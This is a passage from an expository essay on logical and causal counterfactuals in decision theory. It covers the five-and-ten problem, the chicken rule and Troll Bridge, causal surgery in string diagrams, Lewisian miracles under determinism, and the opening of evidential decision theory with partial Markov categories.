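Letting the agent act on whichever proof it finds first removes the asymmetry. Step 2 then depends on the search order, because a proof of P leads the agent to take the five only if it has not already found a proof in favor of the ten. If the agent tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because a short proof from the definition of U() shows that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10.

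However, Demski and Garrabrant show that this fix is fragile. If U() is replaced with a program that provably does the same thing but is harder to analyze, the legitimate proof gets longer because it has to work through the complicated program, while the spurious proof hardly grows and may now come first. Demski remarks in the comments that people who build theorem provers tend to think of proofs as a fixed set that a program searches, so they could easily choose an order that favors the five without noticing. Stipulating a good order wouldn't explain much either. *Addressing decision theory's simulation problem* observes that one might as well say that ideal agents choose correctly because they happen to check the right option first.

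Humans take the ten without this trouble. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that a person who is sure of taking the ten may still have absurd beliefs about the alternative, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the five". These beliefs do no harm because they make the worse option look bad. The formal agent's absurd belief is harmful because it is about the better option.

Absurd beliefs can also make an option look better than it is. In a version from the wiki page *5-and-10*, an agent reasons that it always maximizes money, so if it took the five, the five would have to be worth more than the ten. It therefore takes the five.

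### Two attempts at a definition

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) try to formalize updateless decision theory for deterministic settings. They suppose that the agent's algorithm gives a different output everywhere it runs, rather than that one machine moves differently. Their test case is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The programs must make the same choice, so only the payoffs 2 and 1 can occur.

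Their first attempt uses a graph. One node stands for the algorithm A(), arrows lead from it to both players' actions, and arrows lead from the actions to the agent's utility. If the algorithm's node is set to "cooperate" and the rest of the graph is worked out from there, both players cooperate and the agent gets 2. Setting the node to "defect" gives the agent 1, so the recommendation is to cooperate.

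This answer depends on the graph having the right arrows, and Soares and Fallenstein have no general method for drawing them. Such a method would have to separate algorithms from the physical processes that run them, and recognize the same algorithm in another programming language or in deliberately obscured code. Finding exact copies would not be enough. If an opponent copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the graph needs an arrow to the opponent from the agent's algorithm and another from a source of randomness.

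Even a finished graph would need a rule for how changing one logical fact affects others. The 80% copier refers to the agent's algorithm, so the effect on it is clear. But some programs may be correlated with the agent without referring to it, and others may act on a rough model of it. Soares and Fallenstein can't say how these programs would respond if a mathematical fact about the agent were different.

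Their second attempt drops the graph. The environment is itself an algorithm, E(), which contains the agent, so proofs about E() can replace the arrows. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes o from best to worst and, for each action a, checks whether PA proves "if A() = a then E() = o". It returns the first action for which PA proves this, or a default action if there is none.

In the game between identical programs, the procedure starts with the outcome 3. Neither cooperating nor defecting leads to 3, because the opponent does the same, and PA contains no proof that either does. The next outcome is 2, and PA proves that cooperating leads to it, so the procedure cooperates. The procedure doesn't need to be given the location of the second copy, because the proof accounts for it.

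The procedure also solves the five-and-ten problem. It first looks for an action that provably brings 10. PA could prove that taking the five brings 10 only by proving that the agent doesn't take the five. The agent would then take the five, so PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, no such proof exists. PA can easily prove that taking the ten brings 10, so the agent takes the ten.

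Soares and Fallenstein accept that no computer could run this procedure, because it must know whether a proof exists among infinitely many candidates. They worry more about cases where the useful proofs don't exist. In an environment with chance events, an action may have good prospects without provably leading to any particular outcome. PA may also be too weak when other agents are searching for proofs about this agent.

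Even when proofs exist, they can lead to an uncomfortable result. In their earlier report, Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Slepnev in which a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, both players receive what they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise, they get nothing. The agent can predict the human perfectly. The human has heard this and writes 9, trusting the agent to predict it. The agent's best reply is 1, so it gets $1 and the human gets $9, even though the agent is the better predictor.

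The most basic failure involves an agent that doesn't reason. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes of 3, 2 and 1, and the agent is a program that always returns Low. Soares and Fallenstein use a procedure to identify the program's best action. PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, and therefore also proves "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3", because a false supposition implies anything. If the procedure checks Med before High, it selects Med, though High would be better.

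This can't happen when the procedure evaluates itself. If PA proved that the procedure doesn't take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The procedure would then return either that action, in which case PA would have proved something false, or another one that really does lead to the best outcome. Self-reference therefore prevents the error here, although it made the simpler agent fail. But Soares and Fallenstein wanted a definition of the best action for any agent, and theirs fails for a one-line program. They wonder whether such a program counts as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it does. They are also not sure whether it is meaningful to ask which laws of logic would break if the program returned High.

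### Playing chicken with the universe

The chicken rule, also called "playing chicken with the universe", is a direct way to stop an agent from using proofs about what it will do. Whenever the agent finds a proof that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. If PA is consistent, no such proof exists and the rule is never triggered, because the agent would make the proof's conclusion false. PA therefore can't derive absurd consequences from an action by first proving that the agent won't take it.

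In the five-and-ten problem, the rule breaks step 2 of the Löbian argument. Even assuming P has a proof, PA can no longer prove that the agent returns 5, because the agent might first have found a proof that it doesn't take the ten, and therefore taken it. To rule this out, PA would have to prove its own consistency. In the comments on *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant says that an agent with this rule will prove the right payoffs for both bills if given enough time.

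Another commenter there asks why an agent needs any such rule, and why it can't stop once it has examined its code and seen that it will take the ten. Vladimir Nesov replies that the examination might equally have returned "five". A program needs an instruction for every answer that its examination could return, and a programmer could write "do the opposite". If the agent does the opposite, the situation in which it got that answer never really occurs. But the agent can't know this beforehand, so how it reasons in situations that turn out to be impossible affects what it does in the real one.

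An agent needs to do more than ignore proofs about its own action. Garrabrant imagines two copies of a program, both facing the five-and-ten problem, with a checker that gives them nothing if they choose differently. An agent that disregards "I take the five" may still use Löb's theorem to prove "my copy takes the five", which implies that taking the ten brings nothing. It can also prove that both copies always make the same choice, which makes the ten look better. If the agent takes the five whenever its proofs conflict, both copies take the five.

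The chicken rule has gaps. Garrabrant points out that it was designed for systems that prove every consequence of what they prove. A less orderly search might miss "I take the five" but find "I take the five and 1 + 1 = 2", and reason from that. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it and pictures no number at any other time. Brain scans might allow a proof that the agent will picture a 5, without first proving that it will choose the five. If it chose the ten, it would have pictured a 10, which contradicts the rest of what we know about it, so any claim about choosing the ten becomes provable. The chicken rule doesn't prevent this because it is triggered only by proofs about the choice.

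### Troll Bridge

The best-known case against the chicken rule is Sam Eisenstat's Troll Bridge. An agent can cross a bridge or stay put. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0, and being blown up on the bridge is worth −10. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, which in the simplest version means that the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Most mathematicians are confident that PA is consistent, so crossing appears safe.

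Suppose the agent uses the chicken rule and otherwise takes the action with the highest proven payoff. Suppose also that PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and that the agent crosses anyway. By its code, either the chicken rule made it cross because PA proved that it wouldn't, or it found a proof that crossing has a higher payoff than staying. In the second case, PA proves two different payoffs for crossing, so it again proves that the agent doesn't cross. But the agent does cross, and a trace of the program's run proves this in PA. So PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

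This reasoning can take place inside PA, so PA proves that if there is a proof that crossing brings −10, then crossing brings −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing brings −10, so the agent does not cross.

The agent's refusal is defensible. The agent acts on proofs, and PA can't prove its own consistency, so it could never have proved that the bridge was safe. Its certainty that the bridge would explode is harder to defend. A cautious chess player may avoid a queen sacrifice because such sacrifices usually fail. But it would be odd to avoid one because only a bad player would make it and a bad player would botch the moves that follow. The agent's reasoning is similarly circular, because it treats crossing as a sign that its own logic is inconsistent and then counts that inconsistency as a reason not to cross.

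The problem remains if the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, would find it reasonable for an agent not to cross because it thought PA quite likely to be inconsistent. But an agent that gives probability 1 to what its logic proves and 0 to what its logic refutes won't cross, regardless of its initial beliefs. Demski thinks this distinguishes Troll Bridge from cases in which a troll merely punishes an agent for experimenting. Loosening the agent's respect for logic can block the argument, but he finds this unprincipled because an agent that then improved its logic would make worse decisions.

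*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives Eisenstat's earlier, more abstract version. One action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and any other action yields 5. Eisenstat offered this as a counterexample to a conjecture by Garrabrant that tied logical counterfactuals to proof lengths. In the example, a consequence has the kind of proof the conjecture calls for, but intuitively it is not what would happen if the agent acted.

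### The hole and the context

The five-and-ten problem shows why Demski and Garrabrant consider most of the work to be cutting an agent-shaped hole in the world. A() appears twice in U(). If we cut the hole by replacing both occurrences with a variable a, we get a function f with f(5) = 5 and f(10) = 10. Argmax then picks 10 without a proof search or Löb's theorem.

The function f is also the continuation k of an open game with one decision and nothing to observe. A context in an open game and a hole in Demski and Garrabrant's sense therefore both describe everything outside the agent and leave a place for the agent's action.

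In an open game, k comes from wires that the modeller has already drawn, but the program U() has no wires. If A() returns 5, U() has the same value as a program V() that returns 5 without calling A(). But removing A() from U() leaves a function that returns 10 for taking the ten, while V() returns 5 whatever the agent does.

Anyone who reads the code can tell these two apart. It is harder if the universe contains a second copy of the agent under another name, or a program that computes the agent's output in a different way. If we blank out only the places that mention A(), the copy keeps its old output. If we blank out the copy too, its output changes along with the agent's. Both methods give a valid function, but the best action may differ between them. To choose between them, we have to know what depends on the agent's decision, which is what the counterfactual was supposed to determine.

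A programmer can avoid this problem by hand, by writing U to take a program as its input. The agent can then prove what U returns for a one-line program that always prints 10. The Löbian argument does not apply, because these proofs are about the one-line program, not the agent. The modeller of the entry game did much the same by running the incumbent's program on "enter". This method gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem, but only because somebody has already labelled the parts of the universe that depend on the agent.

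### Subjective, or only a sign of ignorance?

Perhaps there is no correct cut, and agents make counterfactuals up. Demski and Garrabrant take this possibility seriously but don't think it removes the puzzle. Whatever intelligent agents in the real world do when they compare options often works, and a theory of decisions should describe it.

Demski reports in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that Eisenstat responded by accepting the subjectivity and looking for rules anyway. Probability theory allows different starting beliefs but requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. A theory of counterfactuals might likewise allow many opinions about unchosen actions but impose a few constraints. One candidate is that if an agent believes "if I did B, A would follow" and then does B, A must follow, so the agent can test the belief by doing B.

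This view blocks the Troll Bridge argument. The agent may prove that crossing brings −10 and still hold the separate opinion that crossing would bring 10. It can then cross because of that opinion, so its crossing no longer shows that PA is inconsistent.

Demski thinks this allows too much freedom. He argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional expectations (what it expects given that it takes the action), someone can offer it bets that it will accept and that together guarantee a loss. He proposes that the two should agree in real situations but may differ inside a hypothetical one, such as the supposition that PA has proved crossing to be bad. At Troll Bridge, both expectations would then be 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. He had not constructed a theory that guarantees this agreement.

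Another objection is that logical counterfactuals merely reflect ignorance. According to a comment on *How counterfactual are logical counterfactuals*, they make sense only for reasoners with limited resources, who can't yet work out which statement is impossible. This fits many cases well. For example, someone who hasn't done a long multiplication can sensibly consider what would follow from each of several answers.

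The objection fits the five-and-ten problem less well, because the agent there starts out ignorant of its own action and goes wrong in its search for proofs. Demski and Garrabrant accept that perfect logical knowledge makes the problem unavoidable, but they deny that limited knowledge removes it. An agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can run the spurious argument within that 95%. The encryption example also counts against the objection, since the conditional about P = NP seems to hold even after we learn that its "if" part is false.

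A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* instead blames the use of the "if" of logic in place of the "if" of counterfactuals, and finds it unsurprising that this fails. Demski would agree with much of this. In the comments on *Decision Theory*, he says that somebody once seriously proposed an agent much like the one that takes the five, and that people avoid its mistake by ignoring some of what they know about themselves. Specifying which knowledge an agent should ignore is still an unsolved problem.

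Some recent work approaches embedded agents through prediction instead of proof, starting from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner that stands outside its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the failures that people commonly attribute to AIXI as a model of an embedded agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adapts the theory to agents that predict their own actions along with what they will observe. Such an agent can use what it learns about its own behavior as evidence about its environment, including other agents. It doesn't choose by searching for proofs about itself, so the Löbian argument doesn't apply in its original form. But it still needs a prediction for each action it might take, and if it becomes certain that it won't take one of them, the usual formula for conditional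 probability divides zero by zero for that action.

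## Causal diagrams: an alternative is an intervention on the model

An agent that is certain it won't take an action can't calculate the probability of an outcome given that action, because it would have to divide zero by zero. Causal theorists instead replace the part of the model that produces the action, leave the other parts unchanged, and work out what those parts then do. This calculation doesn't use the probability of the action, so it works even when that probability is zero.

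The main argument for this view is that people act for the sake of effects, and much of what is correlated with an action is not an effect of it. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco, 2023) gives the example of a watch. Owning a Rolex rather than a Timex is good evidence that you are rich, since most Rolex owners are rich, but buying a Rolex makes you poorer. Someone who wants to be rich should care about the second fact when deciding whether to buy one. An intervention isolates this effect by cutting the link from wealth to watches and keeping the link from the purchase to the bank balance.

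The view also handles the five-and-ten problem. The agent in that problem went wrong because it reasoned from "I take the ten" in a theory that already implied "I take the five". An intervention removes whatever implied the five, then sets the action to taking the ten. The universe program is unchanged, so it receives the ten as input and returns 10. The supposition no longer contradicts the model, so nothing absurd follows from it.

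### Copying, discarding and determinism

String diagrams make this operation exact. In a copy-discard category, one can join boxes in sequence or in parallel and copy or discard any wire. By definition, discarding one of two copies leaves the original wire, swapping the copies changes nothing, and copying either one again gives the same three copies.

In the main example that Lorenz and Tull use, a wire is a finite set of values and a box from X to Y is a table of non-negative numbers M(y | x). Joining M to a second box N means summing over the wire between them:

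(N after M)(z | x) = the sum over all y of N(z | y) · M(y | x)

Placing two boxes side by side multiplies their entries, and discarding a wire sums over its values. A state is a box without inputs, and a probability distribution is a state whose entries add up to 1.

A Markov category is a copy-discard category in which running any box and discarding its output is the same as discarding its input. For tables, this means the numbers M(y | x) add up to 1 for each x, so the box always produces an output. If a box's output is unused, one can erase the box without affecting anything before it.

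A box is a deterministic map if running it twice on the same input is equivalent to running it once and copying the output. A program without randomness passes this test, and a coin toss fails it. Among tables, the zero state, which assigns zero to every value, also passes. It is not a probability distribution, and no Markov category of probabilities contains it, but it arises from conditioning on an impossible event.

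### A wiring diagram and its interpretation

A causal model has variables and arrows between them that never form a loop. An arrow from smoking to lung cancer means that smoking is a direct cause of cancer in the model. Each variable also has a mechanism, a box that takes the variable's direct causes as inputs and produces its value. Lorenz and Tull show that one can always redraw the arrows as a string diagram with one box per variable, where a wire forks if several other boxes use its value.

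So far, the boxes are only names with inputs and outputs. An interpretation turns the diagram into a model by assigning a set of values to each wire and a table or function to each box. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) defines a causal model as a Markov functor from a free Markov category to another Markov category. The free category contains every diagram one can build from the named boxes. Two diagrams in it are equal only if the general rules of Markov categories make them equal. The functor maps these diagrams to, for example, probabilities, and preserves joining, copying and discarding.

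The separation is useful for a deterministic agent because the fact that its program defects belongs to the interpretation. In the free diagram, the program is just a box called "Row" with an output wire, and replacing it with another box creates no contradiction.

Lorenz and Tull define an intervention as any change of mechanisms that keeps the same variables and creates no loop. The best-known kind, written do(S = s), replaces the box for S with the fixed value s. Bart Jacobs, Aleks Kissinger and Fabio Zanasi worked out this operation for string diagrams and call it surgery. Their version replaces the box with a uniformly random value, as in a randomized trial. Selecting the cases where S = s then gives the same result as do(S = s).

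In one of Lorenz and Tull's examples, age (A) affects background conditions such as education (B), these affect smoking (S), and all three affect lung cancer (L). A law that forced everybody to smoke, or not to, would be the intervention do(S = s). The distribution of cancer and age would then be

P(L, A; do(S = s)) = the sum over all B of P(L | s, B, A) · P(B | A) · P(A).

The original distribution has one more factor, P(S | B), which describes how background conditions affect smoking. Surgery deletes this factor, so the background conditions keep the distribution they have in the whole population. Their distribution among people who smoke by choice would be different.

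An intervention can change how a variable is determined without fixing its value. For example, a gentler policy might leave adults alone and ensure that people up to the age of 21 have a 90% chance of not smoking. To model this, one adds age as an input to the smoking box and replaces the box's table.

### A unilateral deviation is surgery on one box

A causal diagram of the prisoner's dilemma has one box for Row's move, one for Column's move and one for the payoff table. Suppose that both players defect. To find out what Row would get by cooperating, we replace Row's box with "cooperate" and leave the other two boxes unchanged. Row's payoff is then 0. This replacement is the same operation as Nash's (s; rᵢ).

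Surgery holds the other players' strategies fixed but lets their moves change, just as the deviation operator for sequential games does. In the entry game, replacing the entrant's box with "enter" gives the incumbent's unchanged box a new input, so its output may change. If a player observes something before moving, the new box may be a whole new strategy with the same input wires, like the smoking policy with its age limit.

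One can also remove a player's box without replacing it. Lorenz and Tull call the result an open causal model, which is a model with inputs. In a game, the rest of the model takes a move y and returns the payoff that follows from do(move = y). This function is the continuation k of an open game. The causal model therefore supplies the function that the equilibrium test needs, but the player's selection function is still needed to determine which moves are acceptable.

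The same surgery gives causal decision theory's answer to Newcomb's problem, which is to two-box. The agent's earlier character or code affects both the action and the prediction, but no wire leads from the action to the prediction. Replacing the action's box in the diagram doesn't change the prediction, so we compare the two actions within one column of the payoff table, where two-boxing is better by 1.

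In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond and colleagues (2023) distinguish interventions by their timing. Their structural causal games are causal models with variables for the players' decisions, payoffs and policies. An intervention can come before the players settle their policies, so that they can take it into account, or after, so that they cannot adapt to it.

In the entry game, the sign of the entrant's payoff depends on whether the intervention comes before or after the incumbent chooses its policy. In the equilibrium discussed earlier, the entrant stays out and the incumbent would fight. Suppose an intervention makes the entrant enter. If the incumbent has already settled on fighting, the intervention is a unilateral deviation, and the entrant gets −1. If the incumbent learns of the intervention before choosing a policy, it will accommodate, and the entrant gets 1. A public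 commitment to enter, such as building the factory first, is an intervention of this second kind.

### What would have happened to Mary

So far we have asked what an action would bring about. A counterfactual in the stricter sense also takes into account what did happen. Lorenz and Tull use an example from the causal literature. Mary didn't take an aspirin last night and woke up with a headache, and we want to know whether she would still have had the headache if she had taken the aspirin.

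Answering this requires a functional causal model, in which every mechanism is a deterministic function and all chance comes from background variables, one for each ordinary variable. Let X be 1 if Mary takes an aspirin and Y be 1 if she wakes with a headache. Then X = f(U) and Y = g(X, V), where U and V are the background variables.

1. Draw the functions twice, once for the actual world and once for the counterfactual world, and copy U and V into both. This expresses "all else the same".
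2. In the counterfactual world, replace f with the constant 1, so that Mary takes the aspirin.
3. In the actual world, condition on the facts X = 0 and Y = 1 by keeping only the cases that agree with them.
4. Discard everything except the counterfactual headache, and normalize, which means dividing by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that U is 1 with probability 0.3 and that Mary takes an aspirin exactly when U is 1. Let V be the kind of night it is. With probability 0.5, it is a night when she has no headache whether or not she takes an aspirin. With probability 0.3, it is a night when she gets a headache only if she doesn't take an aspirin. With probability 0.2, it is a night when she gets a headache either way.

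The facts rule out a good night. The probability that it is a night on which aspirin helps and Mary takes none is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the probability that it is a stubborn night and she takes none is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Dividing each by their total, 0.35, gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for the two kinds of night, given the facts. If Mary had taken aspirin, only a stubborn headache would have remained, so she would still have had a headache with probability 0.4.

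Without the third step, the answer would be 0.2, the probability of a headache after do(X = 1) on an arbitrary night. Only the conditioning carries information from the actual world to the counterfactual one, through V. This is why Lorenz and Tull's general definition, which allows any number of worlds, requires an observed fact in one world and a question about another. Englberger and Dhami instead distinguish interventions from counterfactuals by how often a diagram uses each box. They prove that a model's interventional distributions correspond exactly to the diagrams that use each box at most once. Mary's diagram is not one of these, because it uses the function for headaches twice.

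Conditioning on facts that the model rules out makes the total in the last step zero. Normalization then returns the zero state, which Lorenz and Tull read as "undefined". So their calculus gives an output for every counterfactual, but the zero state contains no information about what would have happened.

### Counterfactuals without determinism

Mary's answer depends on the distribution over kinds of night, which no experiment could determine. The table gives three possible distributions. In all of them, a headache has probability 0.5 without aspirin and 0.2 with it, so we couldn't distinguish them with a randomized trial.

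| Kind of night | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No headache either way | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Headache only without aspirin | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Headache either way | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Headache only with aspirin | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Mary would still have had a headache | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

The causal framework mostly follows the work of Judea Pearl, who assumes that one such model is the true one, even if nobody can find out which. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, objects that the "kind of night" may not correspond to anything real.

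Beckers argues that chance can appear even in a deterministic world, through the choice of variables. Suppose the finest description of a system has a cause with the values 1, 2 and 3 and an effect that always equals the cause. A scientist records only whether the cause is 1. If it isn't, the effect may be 2 or 3, so the scientist's model involves chance. To remove the chance, the scientist would have to add a hidden variable that decides between 2 and 3. But variables in these models must be able to vary independently, so the hidden variable would also take different values when the cause is 1. The model would then have several ways for the cause to be 1, but the finest description has only one.

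Beckers proposes instead that we use the facts to learn only how a mechanism behaved on the inputs it received. From Mary's headache we learn what happened without aspirin, but not how the mechanism would have responded to aspirin, so that probability stays at 0.2. The third model, where the outcomes with and without aspirin are independent, gives the same answer. Beckers proves that for questions like this one the result agrees with a 2024 proposal by Galhotra and Halpern. He also finds the same independence assumption in a suggestion by the statistician Philip Dawid, who otherwise wants to do without counterfactuals.

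The independence is reasonable only if the model contains every cause of the headache. If it leaves out how much Mary drank, for example, then the headache is evidence about her drinking and so about what an aspirin could have done. Beckers accepts this restriction and says the theory suits computer programs well, since their makers can know everything that goes into them.

Little changes for a deterministic agent, though, because Beckers agrees with Pearl wherever a realistic deterministic model exists. A program with fixed code and input gives its output with probability 1, and modeling a different output still requires replacing its box.

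### Small miracles

In Mary's diagram, the aspirin box has the same background variable in both worlds. Lorenz and Tull point out that if all the deterministic causes of a variable are the same, the variable must take the same value. Without surgery, Mary would therefore skip the aspirin in the counterfactual world too. They compare the surgery to the "small miracle" in David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, a minor violation of the laws of nature shortly before the event, after which history follows the laws again. They add that the surgery doesn't have to be something anyone could carry out, and that their theory differs from Lewis's in important ways.

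Philosophers have argued about whether a rational agent can accept such miracles. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, describes the difficulty. Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic and an agent chooses option a. It seems true that if the agent had chosen otherwise, no law would have been broken. It also seems true that the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. But if no deterministic law is broken, the initial conditions determine everything that follows, including the choice of a. Lewis rejects the first claim, while Cian Dorr rejects the second and holds that the past would have been slightly different all the way back.

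Either answer causes trouble once money is involved. Gallow adapts two bets from Arif Ahmed for an agent who is certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever happens:

| | No miracle | Miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

Bet a is obviously right. But suppose the agent agrees with Lewis that choosing otherwise would have taken a miracle. If it takes a, it gets $10 and believes that b would have paid $11. If it takes b, it gets $1 and believes that a would have paid nothing. Either way b looks better, so causal decision theory recommends b. Dorr's view leads to the same result if we replace "no miracle" with the actual initial conditions of the universe.

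Gallow proposes using surgery on a causal model instead of appealing to miracles. In a model of the first bet, the choice of bet and the occurrence of a miracle both affect the winnings, and neither affects the other. Changing the choice therefore leaves "no miracle" in place, so a brings $10 and b brings $1. A second model treats the initial conditions the same way. This approach requires Gallow to give up a rule of logic that most theories of counterfactuals accept: if two things would each have been true, then so would anything that follows from them together. Calum McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, also keeps the causal idea but argues that the fault lies in its classic formulation, which ignores that the truth of a counterfactual varies with context.

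Adam Elga turned the difficulty into a proof, which Fusco restates. An agent who is confident in a deterministic theory D faces two decision problems. In the first, raising a hand is a bet that D is true and keeping it down is a bet that D is false, with equal prizes. In the second, the agent gets a large sum m if the distant past was in a certain state H, and a small extra sum t for keeping the hand down. According to D, the agent raises the hand if and only if H obtained. A causal theorist should raise the hand in the first problem, because the agent is confident in D, but keep it down in the second, because it is Newcomb's problem with the laws of nature as the predictor.

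Elga assumes that the agent gives no credence, even under a supposition, to combinations that D rules out. On the supposition that the hand goes up, D can be true only if H obtained, so H is at least as probable as D. On the supposition that the hand stays down, H can have obtained only if D is false, so H is at most as probable as the falsity of D. Raising the hand in the first problem makes sense only if D is more probable supposing the hand goes up than the falsity of D is supposing it stays down. In that case, H is more probable if the hand goes up than if it stays down, and raising the hand is better in the second problem whenever t is small enough compared with m.

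Fusco replies that the proof uses one set of beliefs for both problems, while an agent's beliefs shift as it deliberates. Suppose a good predictor has left you $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go there. If you start out 75% confident that she expected you to stay, staying has an expected value of $7.50 and going $3.75. As you decide to stay, you grow more confident that the money is in Hoboken. In a second problem, another predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she expected you to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus in any case. Now going is better by $5, and as you decide to go, you grow more confident that she expected you to go. The same starting beliefs thus lead you to stay in the first problem and go in the second.

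Fusco concedes that one can't end up with both sets of beliefs at once. An agent who faces both offers together has a third problem with its own payoffs, and with these starting beliefs the agent should go. Fusco explains how a causal theorist can give both of the answers that Elga thought incompatible, but doesn't explain what it would mean for the hand to stay down when D and H are both true.

### From broken laws to broken arithmetic

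Surgery on a choice puts aside the laws that led to it. A logical counterfactual about a program would have to put aside arithmetic.

As a calculation, surgery works just as well here. The modeler replaces box A with a box that outputs 10 and computes the result. The new diagram consists of ordinary functions and is consistent, because the modeler doesn't claim that the old program outputs 10. An outsider who runs a different program in the agent's place does the same thing.

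It is harder to say what the result is true of. In Lewis's theory, a miracle happens in a possible world, and that world determines what else would be different. Suppose a fault makes a shop's calculator display 13 for 7 plus 5. The customer pays 13, and every other calculator still shows 12. Now suppose instead that 7 plus 5 itself were 13. No possible world determines whether 5 plus 7 would also be 13, or whether the other calculators would be wrong or show 13 too. A diagram gives an answer only for the quantities that somebody has connected to the sum by a wire, and the answer depends entirely on the wiring.

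Beckers gives a condition that separates the two cases. In a realistic causal model, every combination of values of the variables must make sense, and an intervention that brings it about must be conceivable. This excludes variables that are logically related. A chip's printed output and its program can be separate variables, since chips fail, but a program's code and its correct output on a given input can't be, because the code allows only one correct output. Beckers doesn't claim that every causal model must be realistic. Soares and Fallenstein's graph, which has a node for an algorithm's output, isn't realistic in this sense, and anyone who uses such a model can't justify the surgery by saying that someone could in principle perform it.

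The distinction between laws and logic is less sharp than this suggests. If D and H together imply that the hand goes up, then it is also contradictory to suppose that D and H are true and the hand stays down. Lewis avoids this contradiction by letting the miracle falsify D. Gallow's two models avoid it because one has a variable for miracles and the other has a variable for initial conditions. A single model with both variables would have to include a case where the agent makes a bet other than the one actually chosen while the laws hold and the past is unchanged, which determinism makes impossible. So a causal theorist who wants to hold both the laws and the past fixed already needs an account of impossible suppositions.

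The causal theorist's best reply is that an agent only needs to know what would follow from its physical act, which can be a variable in the diagram. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent whose hand takes the ten gets ten dollars, whatever its program was bound to output. This is correct, and for an agent on its own it seems to be enough. That becomes doubtful once a second machine runs the same program. Changing one machine's act, as a fault in its chip might, leaves the other machine unaffected, whereas a different output of the program would show up in both.

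### What the modeler has to supply

Surgery on a causal diagram gives reliable counterfactuals only if the diagram is correct. Gallow notes that it is easy to write down a model in which Donald Trump would have lost the 2016 election if Gallow had not cut some toenails that day. The model needs only a variable for the toenails, a variable for the election and an equation relating them. The counterfactual is true in this model, but that does not make it true of the world. Gallow therefore needs a separate theory of when a causal model is correct to justify leaving out the arrow from choices to miracles.

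Lorenz and Tull note that the causal framework takes the variables as given and leaves open who or what divides the world into them. Beckers discusses a cue ball that strikes two other balls at once, each lined up with a pocket. If the model records only that a collision took place, then learning that one ball went in changes the probability that the other did, although neither affects the other and the model includes their common cause. Recording the cue ball's exact momentum solves the problem. Beckers complains that nobody has a general, non-circular criterion for choosing the right variables.

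The framework also assumes that an intervention can change one mechanism without disturbing the rest. This holds by definition in the formalism, but it may not hold for an actual agent and its surroundings. For example, it fails if an opponent reads the agent's source code and the diagram shows only the agent's move.

Finally, the modeler has to know how each box responds to inputs it never receives. Lorenz and Tull define a causal model by its mechanisms rather than by the probabilities of events, because those probabilities don't determine how a mechanism responds to inputs of probability zero. If an agent always takes the five-dollar bill, we only observe how the universe responds to that choice, which doesn't determine what the agent would receive for taking the ten. A randomized trial would show this, but the agent would have to pick a bill at random occasionally, which would make it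 a different program.

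## Conditional probability: an alternative is a supposed observation

Surgery needs a diagram that someone has wired correctly. Evidential decision theory, an approach associated with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, needs no arrows. It starts from a probability distribution that covers the agent's own action along with everything else, and it asks what the agent would expect on learning that it had taken a given action. The value of an action a is

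V(a) = the sum over all outcomes o of P(o | a) · u(o),

where u(o) is the utility of the outcome. A causal theorist would write P(o; do(a)) in place of P(o | a).

The best argument for this rule is that its followers do well in Newcomb's problem. As Di Lavore and Román note, an evidential agent gets 1000 almost every time and a causal agent gets 1. Suppose a bystander who knows the predictor's record has to bet on your winnings. The bystander will bet on 1000 if you take one box and on 1 if you take both. You know everything the bystander knows, so you would place the same bets. Why use one set of expectations for betting on your winnings and another for deciding what to do? A causal theorist can answer that a second bystander, who can see into the opaque box, would always want you to take both. The evidentialist will reply that you can't see into the box and have to act on the information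 you have.

### Processes that can fail

A Markov category can describe the agent, the predictor and the payoff table, but it can't impose the condition that the prediction matches the action. Every box always produces an output, so one can't rule out a combination of prediction and action after the boxes have run. Di Lavore and Román therefore allow partial processes, which sometimes fail. In a table for such a process, the entries for a given input add up to at most 1, and the difference between their sum and 1 is the probability of failure.

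A partial Markov category is a copy-discard category with conditionals. Having conditionals means that any process with two outputs splits into a process that produces the first output and another that produces the second from the first output and the original input. Many such categories also have comparators. A comparator takes two wires, passes on their common value if they agree, and fails if they don't, so copying a wire and comparing the copies changes nothing. Comparing a wire with the constant y expresses the observation that the wire carries the value y.

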